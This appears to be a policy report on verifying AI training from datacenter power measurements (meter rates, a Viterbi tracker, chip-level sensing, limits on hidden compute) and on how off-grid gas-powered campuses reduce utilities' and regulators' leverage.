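A 15-minute reading averages 900 cycles of a once-a-second swing. If the rhythm is slightly faster or slower, part of a cycle is left over, but at most about 0.035 percent of the swing remains after averaging. The 30 MW swing would shrink to roughly 10 kW, far too small to notice in a load of 91 MW.

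In the example, one-second averages would make the load look flat at 91 MW, because any one-second period contains exactly one compute phase and one communication phase, wherever it starts. Half-second averages would alternate between 100 MW and 82 MW.

The meter also has to take at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm. If it takes one instantaneous reading per second of a rhythm that repeats 0.9 times a second, each reading falls a little earlier in the cycle than the last. The readings then trace out a false, slow wave that repeats every ten seconds.

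A slower training run is easier on the meter. If each iteration takes ten seconds, a one-second average preserves 98 percent of the swing.

### Which meters are fast enough?

The minimum specification in the table comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the most detailed study of the problem so far.

| Equipment | Typical rate | Can it record a one-second rhythm? |
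|---|---|---|
| Utility billing meter | One reading every 15 minutes | No |
| Grid operator's telemetry | One reading every few seconds at best | No, though it might record a much slower cycle |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 readings a second | Yes, if it measures the data center's own supply |
| Point-on-wave recorder | Thousands of readings a second | Yes, along with much faster oscillations |
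| Minimum specification | Two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less | Yes |

Bashir and colleagues write that most grid equipment is slow because operators never needed to know what any one customer was doing from second to second. Fluctuations in demand cancel out across millions of small customers, so operators designed their telemetry to measure substations or whole regions over minutes to hours.

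Phasor measurement units are the main exception. Utilities already use them at key points on the grid to measure voltage, current and frequency. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), an article for the US Department of Energy, reports that the units detect slow oscillations from data centers very well, including those that repeat every second, but miss or distort fast ones. Point-on-wave recorders, which store the full electrical waveform, detect both kinds but produce so much data that utilities struggle to transmit and store it. Jenkins summarizes a technical report that recommends using the two devices together.

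A meter that only has to record the cadence would need little storage. Two readings a second come to about 63 million a year, which would take up about 250 megabytes at four bytes each.

No large-load rule appears to require a meter of this kind by name. The Southwest Power Pool wants data in real time, and NERC has urged grid companies to install fault recorders, but these usually save data only from around the time of a disturbance. The closest thing to a requirement is a limit on power swings. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the utility Southern Company limits a data center's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55. It applies the limit separately to each narrow frequency band.

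Anyone enforcing that limit needs more than ten readings a second for the lower range and more than 110 for the upper one. A utility that checks compliance continuously would therefore collect enough data to look for training, even though it only wanted to protect the grid. (Who could require such a meter for the sake of AI policy is a separate question.)

### Following a rhythm that wanders

A fast meter alone isn't enough, because a real training run doesn't repeat its steps at a fixed rate. One slow GPU holds up all the others, and overheated chips or congested network links can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for one exact frequency loses the signal when this happens.

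Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves, where analysts also look for a faint tone that changes pitch. Their detector, called a Viterbi tracker, works on five minutes of meter readings at a time:

1. It subtracts the average power, then cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
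3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame. A frequency that stands out gets a high contrast score. This step removes slow changes in the site's total power.
4. It picks one frequency from each frame to form a path through the recording. A path earns the contrast scores along it and pays a penalty whenever it jumps to a different frequency. The algorithm finds the path with the best total.
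5. It reports training if the average score of the best path exceeds a threshold.

Written as a formula, the score of a path is:

score = (sum of contrasts − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

where the size of a jump is the number of frequency steps between one frame and the next. A real cadence drifts gradually, so a path can follow it and pay only small penalties. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random. A path has to either pay for large jumps or settle for weak contrasts, so its score stays low. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73 when the threshold was about 0.91.

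The authors set the threshold so that 1 percent of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

### How well it works in simulation

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they generated power readings from Ko and Zhu's model. In each simulated data center, one big job, either a training run or inference, used 90 percent of the power available for AI work. The rest went to four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust an existing model with further training. The detector therefore had to find one strong rhythm among several weak ones.

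With a meter taking 20 readings a second, the tracker detected every training run whose cadence was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of runs with the most extreme drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent of runs with slight drift and 23 percent with moderate drift.

In tests with a less capable meter, two readings a second still gave nearly full detection, but one reading a second cut it to 33 percent. Averaging over half a second left detection at 94 percent, while averaging over a full second cut it to 32 percent, as the formula would predict. Two readings a second would not be enough for every meter, however. Many meters filter out variation that is too fast for them to record properly, and one with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of cadences.

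At a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. The paper therefore combines results from successive periods and flags a site only when the combined evidence is strong. Under that rule, three of 2,000 simulated innocent sites triggered an alarm within a day.

A developer can try to hide its training, but the attempts that weaken detection are costly, and the combined test still catches most of them within a day.

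These results depend on how realistic the simulations are. The training half of the model is based on published measurements of GPUs and data centers, although Ko and Zhu couldn't check it against a whole facility because companies keep whole-facility measurements private. The inference half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues built it from how inference software schedules requests and have not compared it with real power readings. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will exceed 1 percent. An inspector could set the threshold using readings from the site, but would have to be sure nobody was training there at the time.

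The tracker may also miss slow training runs. It covers iterations of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the *Pre-Dispatch* paper reports much slower cycles. A run with ten-second iterations would complete fewer than two in a 16-second frame. Kimpson and colleagues note that longer frames would let inspectors search lower frequencies. This looks straightforward, but they haven't reported how well the tracker would perform at those frequencies. The method also assumes that the GPUs train in step, which a different training method might not require.

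The paper reports measurements of a single Nvidia A100, which is a poor stand-in for a data center. Because the chip had no others to wait for, the regular swings in its power draw were only a few watts out of about 370. A proper test needs many GPUs training together behind an external meter. The researchers plan to run one but don't yet have the equipment.

### Other loads with a similar rhythm

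The tracker detects a regular cycle, but training isn't the only thing that produces one. In April 2026, Ansari warned in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power monitoring alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation or financial modeling. He also noted that no published study had measured its false-alarm rate.

Kimpson and colleagues have begun to fill that gap, and their results support Ansari's warning. They tested three classification rules, which used either the tracker's score and seven other measurements or related features of the power readings. All three separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then simulated five loads that resembled training but weren't. These included a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation in a loop, a power controller that switched back and forth, and inference with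 requests arriving at regular intervals. Each rule misclassified each of the five loads as training in at least 97 percent of recordings.

Some ordinary inference may also draw power in a regular pattern. A company that tests a model on a huge batch of stored questions can repeat the same steps, with no users to make the timing irregular. A group of servers that only processes long prompts could produce a similar pattern.

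The hardware can add its own rhythms. On the A100, the authors found a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second and came from the chip's power management. This should matter less at a large site. The controllers on 10,000 chips work independently, so their combined cycle would be about 100 times as strong as one chip's, while a synchronized training rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong as it is on one chip.

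Faults in the building's power equipment could cause more trouble for a slow meter. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 cycles per second that a data center's backup power units caused for about two hours. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record this as a false rhythm of 0.7 to 0.8 cycles per second, in the middle of the range where the tracker looks for training. Averaging each reading over half a second would remove about 96 percent of it. A phasor measurement unit would take enough readings to show the true frequency. Inspectors should therefore buy a faster meter than the minimum, since the extra cost is likely to be small compared with the harm of a wrongful accusation.

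Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of each facility's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, and ignoring signals that match. Inspectors would need access to the building to draw up the list. An alarm would still only be grounds to ask questions or inspect the site.

### Batteries installed for the grid

The power swings that would help an inspector also cause problems for the grid, so engineers are working on ways to remove them. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) lists energy storage, added computing work and power controls on the GPUs as options. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes giving each server rack a power supply that smooths its draw before the swings reach the rest of the building.

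Storage can flatten the load completely. In the 100 MW example, a battery would supply 9 MW during each compute phase and absorb 21 MW during each communication phase, so the utility's meter would read a constant 91 MW. The battery would need to store only 1.75 kWh per cycle, a tiny fraction of an electric car's capacity. The expense comes from needing equipment that can handle 21 MW, losing some energy in each cycle, and charging and discharging the battery about 31 million times a year.

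A developer might install all this just to get a grid connection, without meaning to hide anything. Rules like Southern Company's give utilities a reason to install fast meters, but as a side effect they push developers to remove the signal those meters could record.

Partial smoothing would probably leave enough of the signal to detect training. The *Pre-Dispatch* paper's estimate for 100,000 H100s implies a main rhythm with an amplitude of 24.9 MW. A developer would have to remove about 60 percent of that to bring it down to 10 MW. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, losing half of the signal near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points, but losing 90 percent or more near the middle of the range cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent.

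If a battery smooths the load completely, the authors propose putting a meter between the battery and the GPUs, where the load still rises and falls. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training to cancel the swings.

Either meter would sit on the developer's property, whereas the utility normally has its own meter at the grid connection. If the storage serves the whole building or a row of racks, a few extra meters may be enough. If each rack has its own smoothing equipment, inspectors would have to measure inside the racks. A 500 MW campus could have around 3,000 racks at 140 kW each, the figure for Microsoft's Fairwater design.

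### Measuring the chips directly

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

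At this speed, the pattern inside a single iteration is visible. Training, unlike inference, includes a step in which the chip updates the model. The chip spends much of that step moving data in and out of memory, and its power draw becomes noticeably quieter. A meter for a whole building would blur most of this detail.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters that Nvidia builds into its GPUs. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. The counters gave only one reading a second, which would be too slow for a building's power meter. But each reading covered nine quantities, including temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was, so the software didn't have to rely on the cadence. However, the developer's own software reports these readings,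 so an inspector could trust them only if the chips had extra protection against tampering.

The newest study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The software was given examples only of permitted work, with none of training, and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the training recordings, typically within three seconds of the start. The method depends on how well the examples cover permitted work. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of them, the software flagged nearly all idle time.

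The complete version raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is very good for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as the chips in a large training run should.

Inspectors wouldn't need a sensor on every chip. Suppose a hidden run used 10 percent of a campus's GPUs and inspectors put sensors on 44 chosen at random. The chance of missing every GPU in the run would be 0.9 to the power of 44, or about 1 percent. Someone would still have to open the racks, attach the sensors and make sure nobody moved the chips. A single meter on the building's supply is far less intrusive, but it provides weaker evidence and has not been tested in practice.

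### How much computation could stay hidden?

Inspectors may want to know whether a site that is allowed to do some computing did more than it declared. Every calculation uses energy, so the total on the meter should limit how much computing the site could have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how tight that limit is.

They define a bound, β, as the largest amount of hidden computation that would still fit the meter reading, as a fraction of the machine's full capacity for the kind of calculation the developer declared. A β of 0 would mean that the power readings rule out hidden work, while a β of 1 would mean that hidden work could equal everything the machine was able to do in that time.

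The difficulty is that the energy used by one calculation varies. On an A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. Even at one fixed precision, the figure ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. An inspector who knows the total energy therefore can't simply divide by the energy per calculation. The energy limit is:

hidden work ≤ (uncertainty per declared calculation × declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ energy per hidden calculation

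The overhead is what the chip draws when it isn't calculating, which also varies. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity and a hidden calculation costs 0.51 picojoules. The uncertainty in overhead adds 0.26, measured in the same units as β. The result is:

(2.19 − 1.10) × 0.42 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

Hidden work must also fit into the 58 percent of the machine's time that is left. The bound can exceed 1 because the A100 does simpler calculations twice as fast as the declared kind. The time limit is then 2 × 0.58 = 1.16, the same as the energy limit.

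A power meter therefore gives very little information about the amount of hidden work. The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit, since a real machine may not meet all of the worst-case assumptions at once. But a test on a real chip hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the permitted energy total. The true worst case lies between these two figures.

Extra checks and assumptions bring the bound down:

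| What the inspectors know or assume | Bound |
|---|---|
| The power total and the precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on their own chips | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI workloads the authors measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was active throughout, which narrows its possible overhead | 0.059 |

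The second step is hard because energy per calculation depends on the chip's clock speed, so running the work again helps only if the inspectors know the speed at which the developer ran it. No method for checking that speed is ready for use, and without one the bound stays close to 1. The later steps are assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, which a power meter can't confirm. All the measurements come from individual A100s, and a meter for a whole building would also count the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds uncertainty.

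If the 0.059 figure also applied to H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could hide about 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Assuming all of these were useful for training, the site would reach a limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 20 days, 10²⁵ in just over six months, and 10²⁷ in more than 50 years.

A power meter is therefore most useful at a site where an agreement bans all training, because any training rhythm there would be a reason to investigate. At a site that is allowed to train small models, the same rhythm could come from a permitted run, so inspectors would need other evidence of the run's size, such as records from the chips or measurements of the data passing between them.

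## What leverage is lost when a data center leaves the grid?

Tariffs, curtailment orders and utility meters all depend on a grid connection. A campus with its own power plant and no grid connection escapes all three and doesn't have to wait in the queue to connect. Developers have announced far more of these campuses than they have built, and many plan to connect to the grid later.

### How many campuses make their own power?

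By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centers, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Only 4.9 GW, about 4 percent of the total, was operating, and another 15.8 GW was under construction. Both figures come from the research firm Cleanview, which uses air permits, company filings and satellite images. In March, BloombergNEF counted about 114 GW planned worldwide, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States (Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)).

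Announcements are a poor guide to what developers will build. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America's website described its huge Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months because the company had no tenant. Equipment orders are better evidence. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding orders for AI sites, 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. But some of these buyers are speculators who have no site for their turbines.

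Most of this capacity is behind the meter, but much less of it is off-grid for good. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, found four sites running in mid-2026 with 1,990 MW of generation between them. xAI's two sites near Memphis had three-quarters of it, and the first of those has used its generators as a bridge to grid power. The plans for several other sites show how much the arrangements vary:

| Site | Its own generation | Relation to the grid |
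|---|---|---|
| Vantage, Virginia | 132 MW | Runs entirely on its own plant but plans to connect |
| OpenAI's Stargate site, Abilene | About 1 GW planned | Uses gas turbines until its full grid connection is ready |
| Meta, El Paso | 366 MW | Off-grid for five years, then likely to connect |
| Amazon, West Texas | 7.65 GW planned | Off-grid at first |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 2 GW in the first phase | No utility connection planned |
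| Joule, Utah | 4 GW on order | No utility connection planned |

Amazon told Cleanview that it had designed its campus "to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow" (Thomas 2026, *Scoop*). Only the developers of Monarch and Joule plan to stay off the grid, and neither site was running by mid-2026.

### Why developers build their own power plants

Speed is the main reason data centers leave the grid, according to Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF, cited by Newsroom America. Thomas puts the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing capacity in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. At that rate, each year of waiting would cost a 500 MW campus $5.8 billion in revenue, or about $16 million a day.

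Developers also want to avoid the risk that the queue will stop. AEP Ohio accepted no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025, and Texas froze its whole process in August 2026 with four days' notice before a major deadline. A developer that buys power from a private supplier can write penalties for lateness into the contract. Holbrook and colleagues point out that utilities' supply agreements usually have weaker penalties, or none.

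Tariffs matter much less. Thomas mentions AEP Ohio's 85 percent minimum bill as part of the reason for on-site generation in Ohio, but the sums are too small to explain it. For a 500 MW campus, the minimum bill would be:

(425,000 kW × $6.74) + $26,800 = about $2.9 million a month, or $35 million a year

That is roughly two days of revenue. A developer wouldn't build a power plant to avoid it.

### What it costs to do without the grid

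Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data center costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. On that basis, the plant for a 500 MW campus would cost about $2.5 billion, or 72 years of AEP Ohio's minimum bills. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the minimum bill excludes electricity and the plant's price excludes fuel. But the developer has to raise the $2.5 billion before the campus earns anything, and many projects fail at that stage.

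For a company that can raise the money, a faster start easily justifies the cost. At the Microsoft–Nebius price, the campus earns $2.5 billion in 157 days, so the plant pays for itself if it lets the campus open about five months sooner. Holbrook and colleagues put the payback at only 20 days, assuming that a leading AI company earns $100 billion a year from each gigawatt at a 90 percent margin. That assumption is very generous, but the plant would still pay for itself without it when the alternative is to wait several years.

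Part of the cost of leaving the grid is spare generators, because an off-grid campus can't rely on hundreds of other power plants when one fails. Texas has permitted 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Holbrook and colleagues put the campus's computing capacity at 1.4 GW. If cooling and other overhead add 20 to 40 percent, the campus needs 1.7 to 2 GW at peak, which leaves 600 to 900 MW of engines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. By the same ratio, a campus that needs 500 MW at peak would need roughly 700 MW of generators.

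Even with spares, off-grid supply may be less reliable than the grid. Holbrook and colleagues measured the American grid's average availability at about 99.93 percent, or six hours of outages a year. They have seen off-grid designs that aim for 99 to 99.9 percent, or 9 to 88 hours of outages a year. Developers accept this partly because a training run can resume from a checkpoint, though an outage at a site that serves users cuts them off.

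The equipment is also scarce. Gas turbine makers have no free production slots until after 2030. On the resale market, one buyer paid 16 percent above the original price for an earlier delivery slot, or 46 percent with all costs included. Many developers have turned to smaller machines that utilities rarely buy. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that has never sold a power plant.

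An off-grid plant must also handle the rapid swings in AI computing's power demand without help from other generators. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and swings like these wear out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them.

Environmental permits can use up the time a developer hoped to save. A gas-turbine plant generally faces a long federal review, usually run by the state, if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant in a year. Holbrook and colleagues use an illustrative rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a plant that generates 500 MW all year emits:

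500,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ÷ 907,185 g per ton = about 483 tons

The developer would have to find cleaner equipment, accept an enforceable limit on how much the plant runs, or go through the review.

Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how permits and pipeline approvals can hold up a data center's own power supply. The developer split its gas plant in two and asked for an emissions limit of 248.9 tons on one half. State officials found that a limit so close to the regulatory threshold was unenforceable in practice. The developer lowered it to 245 tons, but the plan drew about 7,155 public comments, and in April 2026 the developer replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it. The state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding in August. The project's pipeline was due to open that month but had no approved route.

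### One campus, four arrangements

Suppose a developer is planning a 500 MW campus in Texas. How much leverage utilities and regulators have over it depends on which of four arrangements the developer chooses:

| Arrangement | Delay or refuse | Set terms | See | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power from the grid | The full 500 MW | Connection rules and tariff cover all of it | The utility meters all of it | The full 500 MW, though backup generators may take over |
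| 600 MW of its own generators and a 125 MW grid connection | Only the 125 MW | Charges can cover as little as 125 MW | The utility's meter shows only what the campus draws from the grid | The 125 MW, which its own generators can replace |
| Beside an existing power plant | The state commission can reject the deal | The commission can add conditions | Depends on where the meters are | Up to 500 MW in a grid emergency |
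| Off-grid | None | None | No utility meter | None |

If the campus takes all its electricity from the grid, every power that comes with a grid connection applies to it in full. It can't open until ERCOT and the utility agree, and its meter records all the electricity it uses.

The second arrangement scales down an example from Holbrook and colleagues. Because the campus can generate enough power for its whole load, it can open before the 125 MW connection is ready. If its utility charged an 85 percent minimum like AEP Ohio's, the minimum bill would cover about 106 MW instead of 425 MW. The utility's meter also reveals much less about the campus's load. A reading of 50 MW could mean that the campus is using 500 MW and generating 450, or using 200 MW and generating 150. If the grid operator cuts off the 125 MW, the generators can replace it. The small connection constrains the campus only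 if all the generators fail, because the campus then has to shed 375 MW.

Putting a data center beside a power plant can give regulators more control than an ordinary grid connection does. In May 2026, the Texas commission approved a deal between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. When ERCOT orders it, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. Our campus would face similar conditions if it were beside an existing plant. But the Texas review covers only plants already registered as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025, so a developer that builds a new plant for its campus avoids it.

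Some developers will want to sell surplus power to the grid without buying any. Holbrook and colleagues stress that such a campus isn't off-grid, because it is still wired to the grid through its power plant. The plant needs a connection agreement, and the grid operator can limit its exports. But cutting those exports doesn't stop the plant from supplying the data center.

An off-grid data center needs nothing from the utility, and the utility cannot disconnect it. The developer still needs fuel, an air permit, land where it is allowed to build, and advanced chips, and satellites can still photograph the site.

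### What ends when the connection ends

A campus that is already connected keeps some of its obligations after it stops drawing power from the grid. Suppose the 500 MW campus has a contract with AEP Ohio and moves entirely to its own generators. Its curtailment obligations lose their effect because it has no grid load left to reduce, and the utility's meter reads zero. But the tariff contract continues until the company reaches the earliest exit date and pays the exit fee, about $104 million for a campus this size. Until then, the utility can bill it for power it no longer uses.

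A developer can keep its place in the grid connection queue while its campus runs off-grid. Liberty Energy and PowerBridge plan a 2 GW campus in West Texas that would start on its own power in late 2027 and could connect to the grid in 2028. Holbrook and colleagues report that the campus would probably be part of ERCOT's Batch Zero. While a developer waits, ERCOT can still demand information and delay the connection, but it can't stop computing that has already begun. ERCOT keeps this leverage unless the developer withdraws its request.

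Federal emergency powers are less clear. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act mentions temporary connections of facilities, so the Secretary of Energy could in principle order an off-grid plant to connect and supply other customers. But building a high-voltage connection for a plant this size would take far longer than the week or so that the 2026 backup orders lasted.

When an off-grid campus connects, the utility gains a meter and a contract, but disconnection remains a weak threat because the developer can keep the original power plant as backup. If that plant burns gas from its own pipeline, a disconnected campus would run as it did before it joined the grid. With diesel backup instead, a campus of this size would need a fuel truck every 13 minutes during a long outage.

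### Gaps in federal surveys and reliability rules

A power plant without a grid connection can also be missing from federal records. Form EIA-860, the EIA's annual inventory of power plants, has traditionally covered only plants that have at least 1 MW of capacity, are connected to the grid, and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A 700 MW gas plant that serves a single off-grid campus would be left out, even if it were one of the largest in its state.

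The EIA's proposed survey of data centers could fill part of this gap, since its size threshold would apply to off-grid campuses as well as connected ones. But the answers would be confidential and perhaps voluntary.

Reliability rules leave a similar gap, though more justifiably, because an isolated plant can fail without affecting the interconnected transmission network. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, the basis for NERC's standards, covers that network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, so an isolated plant's owner would normally have no reason to register with NERC. The proposed standards for computational loads would not cover an isolated campus either, since they apply to loads connected to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more.

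This makes sense as grid policy, because NERC has no need to study how 500 MW of servers will respond to a voltage dip on lines they don't use. But it also means that no grid company will ask an off-grid campus what its servers are for, as NERC now wants grid companies to ask connected sites.

### How the law treats off-grid sites

The Texas freeze of August 2026 applied to projects seeking a connection through ERCOT. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that behind-the-meter projects with no ERCOT connection might be exempt, along with projects in about 50 Texas counties outside the ERCOT region. This possible exemption gave developers with a gas supply and generators a strong reason to start up without an ERCOT connection, which lawyers were already suggesting to developers in a hurry.

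Seven weeks later, Governor Abbott's order to pause environmental permits closed much of this route, because gas plants and diesel generators need air permits from the state's environmental agency (Foxhall, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, 2026). The order had no minimum size and no exception for on-site generation or sites outside ERCOT (National Law Review, *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers*, 2026), so it could delay an off-grid campus that the grid freeze did not cover. However, it was doubtful that the agency could legally delay permits for long, because Texas law requires it to grant an air permit within a reasonable time once an application meets the conditions.

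The pause lasted about two months. Cleanview reports that in the first week after it ended, Texas approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas plants for data centers, bringing the total with permits to about 26 GW. Cleanview expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before Governor-elect Hinojosa takes office. She said in November that she lacks the power to stop data centers that already have permits.

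Other laws make leaving the grid easier. New Hampshire exempted off-grid electricity suppliers from utility commission oversight in August 2025, according to The Dartmouth's *New energy law deregulates off-grid energy providers* (2025). Without such an exemption, a company that sells power to a data center could become a public utility under state law. Under New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXXIV*, an exempt supplier can't connect to the grid, even for backup, and its system can't cross a public road or a state line. A supplier that later connects loses the exemption, according to LegiPlex's *House Bill 672* (2025).

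The Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act, or DATA Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would do something similar at the federal level. It would exempt isolated electricity suppliers from the Federal Power Act and the related rules of FERC and the Department of Energy, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Senate Proposes Bill to Exempt Isolated Large Loads from Federal Regulation* (2026). Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands* (2026) reports that a House version followed in April. Both bills went to committee.

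The exemption would apply only to new systems that serve new loads. According to JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*, those loads must never have had a retail electricity supplier, and the system would have to be physically separate from the grid and all regulated utilities. A campus that already buys power from AEP Ohio therefore couldn't qualify by disconnecting. The exemption would cover rates, reliability standards and corporate governance, and it would end if the supplier chose to connect to the grid (LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB3585* (2026)).

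For a fully isolated campus, the bill would mostly confirm that federal grid regulators should not regulate it. It would presumably also remove the Secretary of Energy's theoretical power to order a temporary connection. A site that used its own power plant only until it could connect to the grid would lose the exemption when it connected, just as the ordinary rules began to matter.

R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter in Support of Removing Federal Barriers to Off-Grid Power* argues that off-grid power protects other customers and lets developers move faster than the grid allows. Other customers don't pay for transmission lines to an isolated campus, but they do compete with it for fuel, so they are only partly protected. According to Newsroom America, Matthias Fripp of the research group Energy Innovation told reporters that greater demand for gas could raise prices for the roughly 60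 percent of American households that heat or cook with it.

Local residents can lose influence too. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants that includes no public notice or hearing. In West Virginia, Amy Margolies, who opposes an off-grid project near her home, complained that legislators had "removed local control completely", according to The Independent's *Big Tech is building its own ‘power grid’*.

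The White House has encouraged companies to supply their own power but has not required them to leave the grid. In his February 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge", under which the administration would tell large technology companies that they must provide for their own power needs (Heatmap's *Trump Pitches a ‘Ratepayer Protection Pledge’ Against Data Center Hikes*). Companies signed it the following month. The pledge is voluntary, and signatories promise not to pass data center costs on to households (Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, 2026). A company could keep that promise by paying for a new plant that feeds the grid, and its campus would then remain subject to all four powers.

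### Do stricter grid rules drive data centers away?

If a regulator makes grid connections too slow or demanding, developers may build their own power plants and escape its oversight, leaving it with less leverage than it started with. This is a serious objection to strict grid rules, and the timing of developers' announcements gives it some support. They announced 92 percent of the capacity in Thomas's count after the start of 2025, the year Texas passed Senate Bill 6 and AEP Ohio's tariff took effect. Thomas thinks the Texas law may have accelerated the trend in that state.

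The rules themselves seem to have led few data centers to generate their own power. Requests to AEP Ohio fell by about 24 GW as the utility introduced its study fees and tariff. By mid-2026, the two projects Thomas found adding behind-the-meter generation in Ohio totaled 736 MW, or 3 percent of that drop. More projects may follow, and some developers may have moved to other states.

The situation is similar in Texas, where the 26 GW of permitted on-site gas equals about 5 percent of the 474 GW in ERCOT's queue. About 21 GW of that gas had permits before the environmental pause. The freeze can't have caused developers to plan most of those plants, since air permits take months to obtain and the freeze had begun only seven weeks earlier. It may still cause more projects to leave the grid in 2027.

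The effect of stricter rules also depends on whether they add delay or expense. A rule that adds a year to the queue costs a 500 MW campus $5.8 billion in lost revenue, more than twice the price of building its own power plant. A $25 million deposit is less than two days of its revenue. If deposits remove enough speculative requests to shorten the queue, they might keep serious developers on the grid. Regulators can therefore require a lot of money and information before a developer would rather leave, but they can't add much delay.

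Few companies want to keep a data center off the grid forever, which is the best reply to the objection that leaving the grid removes a utility's leverage. A shared grid is usually cheaper and more reliable than a private one, and a connection lets a campus sell surplus power or use its own generators as backup. Amazon, Meta and Vantage all have off-grid sites that they expect to connect or probably will. A utility can attach conditions to that connection, even if it can't stop these companies from starting without one.

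That reply may weaken if the grid keeps falling behind. Holbrook and colleagues expect the grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, and they already consider on-site power increasingly competitive for the largest projects. Their company sells data on this industry, but equipment orders do suggest that developers are serious about on-site power. Some buyers may decide that a power plant they have already paid for is good enough.

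The companies that can afford to leave the grid are also the ones whose AI systems matter most to policymakers. Thomas reports that AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have leased over 10 GW of capacity that on-site plants will power, and Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* describes Anthropic as one of the largest buyers. A small developer that can't raise $2.5 billion stays on the grid and remains subject to its rules.

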